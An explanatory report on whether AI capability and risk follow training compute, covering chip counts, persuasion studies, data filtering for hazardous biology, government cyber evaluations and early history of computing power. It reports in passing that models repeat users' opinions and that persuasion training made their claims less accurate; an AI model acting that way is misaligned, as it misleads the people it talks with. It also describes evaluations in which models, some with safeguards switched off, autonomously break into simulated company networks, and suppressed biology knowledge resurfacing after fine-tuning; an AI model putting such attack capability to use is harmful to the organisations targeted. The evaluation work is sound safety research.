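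The models that Meta did release were much smaller. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters on each token and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, according to Meta's description of the model, which gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than DeepSeek used for V3, although Meta also trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs, and the calculation leaves out the compute this added. The size of Meta's chip stock is therefore a poor guide to the training compute of the Llama 4 models it released.

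Meta responded by spending heavily on both people and hardware. It hired researchers from its competitors, paid about $15 billion in a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and promised its new AI division "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta evidently thought that a shortage of chips was only part of its problem.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024. Its technical report says that training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

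2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

On DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, this would take about 57 days. The claim is consistent with the size of the model. V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 33% of the chips' 16-bit speed, just inside the 15–35% that Denain and Wu consider realistic for the H800. DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, so it used less than 33% of the speed available. These figures can be explained without supposing that the company secretly used more chips for this run.

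The $5.6 million covers V3's pretraining, further training on long texts, and post-training. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments with the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the later work that turned V3 into R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of that later training at $294,000, again counting only chip rental.

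R1 came out in January 2025 and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. Many news stories then presented $5.6 million as the full cost of creating a leading AI system and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. Some commentators concluded that developers would need fewer advanced chips. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion.

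The comparison was misleading because it set the cost of one training run against the cost of whole companies' hardware. Denain and Wu studied two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took 12% to 23% of their research and development compute spending. If the share was the same at DeepSeek, it would have spent about $25 million to $45 million on compute to develop V3.

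DeepSeek also needed access to far more hardware than it used in the final run. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the investment fund behind it had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed this, and the fund may have used some of the chips for trading. If the estimate is right, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 were about 4% of the total.

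DeepSeek itself has said that limited computing power holds it back. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that restrictions on advanced chips were a problem for the company but money was not. In its report on V3.2, a later model published in December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less training compute. The company planned to increase pretraining compute to close the gap.

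V3 scored 75.9% on MMLU-Pro, according to DeepSeek, compared with 73.3% for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with about 12 times as much compute. Llama came out five months earlier, so general progress in the field is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Meta had also chosen a simpler design that uses every parameter for every token. DeepSeek's methods saved a lot of compute on this kind of model, but the company still wanted more chips.

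### Installed chips and chips used for training

Only a small share of the chips a company has bought may be training its released models at any one time.

New chips have to be installed before they can be used. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, though it later cut the time to weeks. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. Overheating also delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025.

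Companies then divide the working chips between many uses. Meta needs a large share of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and Google rents many of its own to other companies. Epoch's estimate for Google shows how much difference this makes:

chips Google owned: 4.98 million H100-equivalents

installed and running, about 69%: 3.42 million

available to Google DeepMind, about 46% of those: 1.58 million

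DeepMind also has to run models for users and test new ideas, and OpenAI has to divide its chips too. Denain and Wu estimated from 2024 spending that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute. Half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025, so if that share held, final runs used the equivalent of about 84,000 H100s on average, out of 1.74 million. That is just under 5% of the total, close to the 4% estimated for DeepSeek. The similarity may be a coincidence, since OpenAI's figure is a yearly average based on spending and DeepSeek's counts the chips in a single run.

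Even the chips assigned to training are not always in use. Researchers often stop to analyse results before deciding what to try next, and the chips may be mostly idle in the meantime. Serving customers keeps chips in steadier use because developers can predict demand better.

Chip ownership can also be a misleading measure of how much compute a developer uses. According to Epoch AI, xAI was unusual among companies that only develop AI because it owned most of the compute it used, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October. In a ranking by ownership, all of this hardware would be listed under SpaceX, including chips that now run Claude.

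### Hardware and capability in 2026

Which data centre is largest depends on what you measure. In November 2026, New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had the most power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Estimates like these are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the true order could differ.

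Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. The New Carlisle site uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200. These numbers compare peak 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains, so the ranking doesn't show how much training each site can actually do.

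In May 2026, Epoch considered Anthropic and OpenAI the leaders in multi-step coding tasks, with Google DeepMind behind them and Meta trying to catch up. xAI's own president said that it was behind as well. The main difference from the hardware estimates for the end of 2025 is that Anthropic ranked ahead of Google DeepMind. So hardware and capability are somewhat connected, even if the developer with the biggest data centre doesn't have the best model.

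Part of that connection arises because companies with good models earn more money and can rent more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, shortly before it rented Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* says that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. The end of 2024 is a better test of whether hardware came first. Anthropic then had about as much hardware as xAI, perhaps slightly less than Meta, and roughly half as much as OpenAI. Its models still beat OpenAI's at coding during 2025.

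These cases show that hardware is not sufficient. Meta and xAI could both pay for training runs on the same scale as the leaders', but their models fell behind. The cases can't show that hardware is unimportant, because all five companies had enormous amounts of it. Nobody knows how good Grok would have been with a tenth of the chips, or how much better DeepSeek-V3 would have been with ten times as many. xAI's progress is also evidence that hardware matters. Three years after xAI was founded, Epoch counted it among the world's leading AI developers, and it is hard to see how it could have got there without Colossus.

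## Do dangerous capabilities grow with training compute?

Some dangerous capabilities grow with training compute, but at very different rates. Persuasiveness rises slowly with compute. Knowledge of hazardous biology depends heavily on whether the training data contain it. Hacking ability has grown very quickly between model generations, but developers changed their data, methods and compute at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from compute.

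The most useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed one thing and held the rest fixed. Researchers have run such experiments on persuasion and biology, but for hacking, testers have mostly had to compare finished AI systems.

### Persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers came from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had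 no persuasive conversation, and reported the difference in percentage points. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

To measure the effect of scale, the team gave the same post-training, using 100,000 example conversations, to open-weight models trained with between 7 × 10²¹ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. What the paper calls "effective compute" is ordinary training compute for these models. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with an extra 1.83 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The models came from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, with different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of compute.

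The link with scale almost disappeared among models post-trained by their own developers. A tenfold increase in scale was associated with only 0.32 points more opinion change, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or Grok 3 (9.05), although both of those models probably took far more compute to train. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by only 8.62 points. The researchers believe the two GPT-4o versions were the same size and differed only in post-training.

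| What changed | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute, same post-training | +1.83 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o, in a direct comparison | +3.50 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, open-weight models | +2.32 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations, open-weight models | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
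| Giving the model personal information about the user | +0.43 |

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was worth 1.59 points. At that rate, matching the gain from OpenAI's newer post-training would take:

3.50 / 1.59 ≈ 2.2 tenfold increases, or about 160 times more compute

The reward model in the table was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that that version took about 50 times more training compute than Llama 3.1 8B.

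The result is less impressive for small models than it looks, because the system relied on GPT-4o to choose the small model's replies, and OpenAI had already spent a large amount of compute on GPT-4o. Writing 12 replies and discarding 11 also uses more run-time compute than writing one. The same technique added much less to models that their developers had already post-trained, about 0.63 points on average.

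Prompting required almost no extra compute. The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.34 points with a basic instruction to 10.60, a 27% increase.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains in persuasion are likely to come more from post-training and prompting than from scale. That follows for a developer who already has a large model and is choosing between a better method and ten times more compute. But scale still matters. Among the models with identical post-training, the largest used about 5,000 times more compute than the smallest. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, that adds up to about 6.8 points, more than any other change in the table.

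Whatever caused the gains, AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in the written conversations studied in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

### Hazardous biology

A direct test of whether compute is enough to produce an ability is to train two models with the same design and compute on different data. If compute were enough, both would acquire the ability.

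O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran this test for knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and scientific material. For the others, they first used software to remove documents that seemed to deal with hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed any document with two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The researchers then repeated some of the remaining text for these models, so that every model processed the same number of tokens. A more selective filter, which used a small AI model to check the suspicious documents, added less than 1% to the compute.

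The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts. The questions cover facts that are harmless but close to what someone planning a biological attack would need. The original test is a poor measure of knowledge, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they showed the model each answer without the other options and measured the probability it assigned to that answer.

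In the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the ordinary model on the multiple-choice version. The filtered and ordinary models were trained with equal compute and performed about equally well on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but they differed greatly in their knowledge of hazardous biology. This comparison is better controlled than the one between Chinchilla and Gopher, which also differed in size.

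The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, anyone able to run this extra training could easily run more of it, since 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of what the models had originally processed. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and actually dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble.

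Filtering did not prevent the models from answering correctly when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. The models lacked only the information and had kept the general skills needed to use it. A filtered model with access to a search tool might therefore make up for some of the gap, although a person could use the same tool without the model.

These were also small, weak models. A much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data, but the experiment didn't test this. A multiple-choice test also doesn't show that a model could help someone carry out laboratory work. Still, the experiment refutes the idea, at least at this scale, that training with a given amount of compute necessarily gives a model hazardous knowledge. It also suggests that a model can acquire this knowledge with little compute, because the unfiltered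 model scored above 50% on the original test with about 1/1,700 of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Some biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, have abilities that would be hard to get from a general language model of the same size. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, trained the largest version of Evo 2 (2025) with 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. That works out at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Scientists have used models from the Evo family to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, and the model performed poorly on them. Here too, the choice of data determined which skills the model gained from its compute. Designing a sequence is still far from making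 a weapon, which also takes laboratory skills and materials that no model supplies.

### Hacking across model generations

AISI's main test of hacking ability is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. Testers give the model initial access to the network and up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. The network has deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it.

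AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

| Model | Release | Attempts that finished all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
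| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | After April 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

Mythos Preview may well have used more training compute than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure for either model. The models could also differ in their data, in how much reinforcement learning they had on programming and security tasks, and in many smaller ways. The results show that hacking ability grew, but not how much each factor contributed.

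AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the second version of Mythos Preview as a newer checkpoint, meaning a later snapshot of the same model. The improvement therefore came without a new model, probably through further post-training. But with only ten attempts per version, the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still have had at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, is better evidence, because the first version never completed it and the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

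Kimi K3 is a useful case because the Chinese company Moonshot AI disclosed its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. That is about four times as many as DeepSeek V3. The newsletter found that Kimi K3 typically matched or came just behind the leading American models on general tests, although Clark saw signs of brittleness. It was much further behind on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found it significantly weaker than the most recent leading models at attacking a simulated network and at turning software flaws into working attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it succeeded on the simulated network in one of ten attempts.

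Kimi K3's parameter count alone isn't enough to determine its training compute, but the model shows that a very large system can have good general scores without reaching the frontier in hacking.

Developers of open-weight models tend to catch up with closed models fairly soon. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

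By December 2026 the original test was too easy for the leading models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger security and no attack route planted by the designers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

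That difference is too large to be luck, but a configuration error made the test easier than AISI had intended by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice and respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, had no real users, and lacked the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. A company with competent defenders could be much harder to break into.

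### How run-time compute changes the results

Some of the growth in hacking scores comes from compute used after training. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That budget is 25 times larger, or about 4.6 doublings:

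(30 − 5) / 4.6 ≈ 5.4 percentage points for each doubling

The first 5.4 points would take an extra 2 million tokens, but another 5.4 points beyond 30% would take an extra 50 million. Returns diminish quickly, but even with a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the model could not solve them. AISI has since found that the latest models score even higher with 100 million tokens or more.

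Extra tokens help some models much more than others. Older models tended to lose track of what they had done or repeat their mistakes, and soon stopped improving. Models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Training therefore seems to determine how much a model can gain from run-time compute. This can't be attributed to training compute alone, because developers were also changing how they trained models for long tasks. The effect also may not extend to other kinds of work. AISI notes that results from METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, suggest it doesn't hold for all software engineering.

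Larger run-time budgets can't explain all of the recent progress. For one set of short tasks, AISI gives every model the same budget of 2.5 million tokens. It estimates the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that each model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded this trend. The estimate for long tasks is uncertain because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, but the models clearly improved at a fixed budget.

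Using a finished model takes far less hardware than developing one. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run against Zero Energy used 73 million tokens and cost $168. According to AISI, a 100-million-token attempt on the 32-step network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models did not get as far. Once a capable model's parameters are public, a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop many people from running it.

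### Small models and the flaws Mythos found

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it highlighted serious flaws that the model had found in widely used software. The security company AISLE soon argued that much smaller models could do a lot of the same work. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* concludes from this that skill in security doesn't increase smoothly with model size, and that the software and expertise around a model matter more than the model itself. AISLE sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

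AISLE extracted the code containing the flaws that Anthropic had shown and gave it to small open-weight models. All eight models recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, according to AISLE's summary, quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One used only 3.6 billion parameters per token. Another small model worked out the main part of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a similar system.

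Critics replied that AISLE had already done the hardest part by choosing which code to examine. A large program can contain millions of lines of code, most of it harmless, and a researcher looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know which lines to check. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says AISLE also described the kind of flaw to look for and gave hints about it.

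False alarms are also a problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the small models flagged the flawed code in 18 of 18 cases, but also flagged sound code in 12 of 18 cases. At those rates, if a program had 1,000 functions and one was flawed, the models would flag the flawed function and about 666 sound ones, and someone would have to check them all. Eighteen cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but in a large program even a much lower rate would hide the real flaw among many false alarms.

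Another security company, Semgrep, tried the test with less help. In its *Needles and haystacks*, several models searched the entire file that contained a flaw, and none found it. When the researchers showed them only the relevant function, the models came closer, but none reliably identified the main problem. They could once the instructions explained how the flaw worked. This supports the critics, because success depended on information that only someone who already knew about the flaw could provide.

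AISLE then built a scanner that uses small models to search a whole codebase without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with the model that uses 3.6 billion parameters. It also reports new flaws in FreeBSD that its maintainers have confirmed. AISLE knew about the original flaw while building the scanner, which could have influenced the design. The new flaws are better evidence because nobody could have given the models hints about them.

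AISLE's approach replaces some training compute with run-time compute and carefully designed software. Users can run a cheap model on every part of a program, whereas with an expensive one they might have to guess where to look. Users of this approach still need a way to separate real flaws from false alarms.

Finding a flaw is also only one stage of an attack. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* accepts that Mythos may still have an advantage in turning flaws into working attacks. The results for Kimi K3 are consistent with this, because it was well behind the frontier at that task. Small models have probably closed much of the gap in finding flaws, but there is no comparable evidence that they can carry out a long attack from start to finish.

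### Ability and disposition

All of these tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to. AISI instructed Mythos Preview to attack the simulated network, and it tested both Astra models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. The tests don't measure disposition, which is how often a model would do something harmful without being asked, or agree to do it for a stranger. Disposition can vary independently of capability, so a highly capable model might refuse every dangerous request.

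Training can stop a model from showing hazardous knowledge without removing that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with ordinary models trained to suppress hazardous biology through circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. At first the two approaches worked about equally well. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. The filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge, but the others quickly began showing it again, so they had evidently had it all along.

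Filtering training data works less well on a model's dispositions than on its knowledge. Other teams removed toxic and harmful text from the training data, and some of the resulting models became easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to know hazardous biology, but doesn't need any particular facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. Nobody has tested this hypothesis on models near the frontier.

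There is less evidence on whether larger models are more inclined to behave badly. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions, and that training on human feedback didn't remove this tendency. Telling people what they want to hear is a fairly mild fault, and the models tested were far less capable than today's.

The persuasion experiments give clearer evidence about training methods. The post-training and prompting that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The reward model scored replies on how persuasive they were likely to be and did not reward accuracy itself. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, which differ greatly in size, went through the same process, and a developer could apply it to either model without buying a larger cluster.

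## Were computers called dangerous for their speed before large AI models?

Yes, governments restricted fast computers because they could help develop weapons, long before anyone trained a large language model. In the 1990s the United States limited exports according to a computer's theoretical speed, and in 2000 Japan put export controls on a games console. AI researchers separately argued about whether enough speed would produce machine intelligence. They mostly disagreed about when that would happen, and seldom called the computers themselves dangerous.

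### Moravec's million-fold gap

Hans Moravec, then at Stanford University, argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that AI research was going badly because its computers were about a million times too slow. He reached this number in two ways.

He first considered eyesight. He estimated that the human visual system does the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations a second, such as detecting edges, each on a whole image of a million points. The PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories, would have needed 160 seconds for just one of them:

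10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times too slow

Moravec then compared switching speeds. A brain with 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, could produce 40 × 10¹² bits a second. The PDP-10 could produce at most about 10⁷. The brain's figure was about four million times higher, which Moravec rounded to a million because both figures were so rough.

Moravec thought intelligence might be fairly easy to build, since evolution had produced it separately in octopuses, birds and mammals. He compared AI to early aviation, in which inventors with weak engines struggled to get off the ground. With enough power, even a badly designed aircraft would fly, and engineers could then improve it by experiment. He also sketched a network for linking many processors and ways to program them, so he did not think speed alone would be enough.

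Moravec expected a million dollars to buy enough computing for human-level intelligence within about ten years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 version of the essay, he wrote that intelligent machines might eventually replace evolution based on DNA. This drastic prospect concerned what intelligent machines might become, and he was asking for faster computers rather than warning against them.

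A strong early criticism came from inside Stanford. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a short note filed under the initials JMC, apparently those of John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory. He doubted that the AI methods of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster. He also pointed out that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one large image in 160,000 seconds (just under two days). Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a method that needed only more speed, he could have run it slowly and shown that it worked.

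This argument is strong for any single task with a known method, but weaker against Moravec's broader point that researchers find good methods by trying many, which they can't do if each attempt takes two days. McCarthy, if he wrote the note, accepted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

### Comparing computers with the brain

Moravec's ten-year forecast failed partly because hardware prices fell much more slowly than he expected. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he wrote that in 1990, $1,000 still bought only about one MIPS (a million instructions per second). The forecast's failure therefore doesn't show whether a million times more power would be enough.

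In the same paper he made a new estimate based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach this speed before 2030.

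He also attributed the field's slow progress to a lack of computing power. General computing power grew about a hundred-thousand-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers could not afford the fastest machines, and their programs kept running at around one MIPS. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs that could read text and recognise speech soon followed.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this proved much. In *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that Moravec's examples came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on processor speed. Those researchers had instead chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and faster chips might not help with those. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, thought the retina was a poor guide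 to the rest of the brain. He made a rough count of signals between groups of neurons and got 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Replying to Hanson, Moravec called computing power "the pacing factor for AI" but accepted that other obstacles would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines. In his example, 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20. If all but ten were fired and each of those ten got a supercomputer, they would have enough power in year 14. He doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error in that time.

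An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed about ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain, if one FLOP counts as roughly one instruction. The H100 costs far more than a home computer, but his hardware forecast was still very good. However, the chip also needs a trained model, and training takes far more computing than Moravec's figure might suggest. At his estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, training Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about 12,000 years.

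Moravec partly foresaw this. He suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer, then copy the results into every robot. At that speed, training Llama would still have taken 12 years.

### Sutton's case for general methods

The best-known modern version of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found that methods that could use growing amounts of computation had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of a subject.

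In his examples, researchers build what they know into a program, which helps at first and then stops helping. A more general method later overtakes it as computation gets cheaper. In chess, this method was deep search through possible moves, and in speech recognition it was statistical learning from large amounts of data. Many of the specialists had spent years on approaches that became obsolete.

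Sutton wrote in "The Bitter Lesson" that using computation was the only thing that mattered in the long run. His claim is about methods that can make use of computation, though people sometimes cite the essay as proof that compute is all that matters. He named two such methods, search and learning, and thought researchers should concentrate on finding methods of this kind. A program that relies on hand-written rules gains little from a faster chip beyond finishing sooner.

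Sutton's examples show why the method matters. Computers mastered Go about 20 years after chess, and programs had to learn to judge positions as well as search through moves. Modern image-recognition systems also keep a little human design, such as convolution, which applies the same pattern detector to every part of an image. The essay is a short historical argument with examples that favour its conclusion. Sutton doesn't estimate how much compute any ability needs or discuss whether the resulting systems would be dangerous.

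### The reply from Allen and Greaves

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had made the opposite case eight years earlier in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They were answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected accelerating progress in computing to produce superhuman machine intelligence by about 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because running existing software more quickly doesn't make it more intelligent. Developers would need much better software, which they could write only after gaining a deep scientific understanding of human thought.

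Allen and Greaves expected this understanding to come slowly. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". Brain science had also advanced irregularly, while chips had improved steadily.

*Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lays out Allen's argument that developers could get the software by understanding the brain, copying one in detail, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these by 2045. AI Impacts concluded that he had not given enough evidence about the pace of progress to support this.

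*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes Kurzweil's reply at length. He argued that the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome that specifies it, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. He also noted that much of AI had progressed without great insight into how the brain does the same tasks.

Later events support Allen and Greaves on the importance of software. Gundlach and colleagues found large gains from replacing older designs with transformers, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same training compute. But Allen and Greaves now look wrong about the need to understand human thought first. Developers had no complete theory of cognition when they built systems that write working programs and break into simulated networks. They wrote a training method, and training produced most of the detailed solution.

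This is close to what Sutton recommended, and it is also why Moravec deserves some credit. Better methods were essential, but nobody could have tested them at scale on a one-MIPS computer.

### Export limits based on speed

Weapons designers were among the first users of very fast computers. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec explained that AI researchers could rarely use supercomputers because most of the machines were in American nuclear weapons laboratories or at the National Security Agency, which used them to break codes. The US government therefore had reason to worry about who else bought one.

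In the 1990s, the US government set export limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated this number from the processor's design, without running any program. An operation on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds of one on 64-bit numbers. The result was a machine's speed under ideal conditions, like the peak speeds that chip makers quote today.

From 1996 the limits also depended on the destination. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers, in about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Congress then required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries.

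Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer launched in August 1999, crossed the lower limit. Apple advertised it with tanks surrounding the computer and claimed that the government had classified it as a weapon. This was an exaggeration, because the G4 was only fast enough to trigger export rules, and no official had found it especially useful to an army. The government had already announced that it would raise the limit to 6,500 MTOPS, and the change took effect in January 2000. By early 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, because computers as fast as the G4 had become too common to control.

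### Which weapons needed which computers?

A speed limit on computer exports makes sense only if some important military task needs a computer faster than the limit. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart examined this in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study of export policy. They compared the speeds military applications needed with the speeds of computers so widely available that governments could no longer control them. If a task needed less speed than those computers offered, restricting exports would do little to prevent it.

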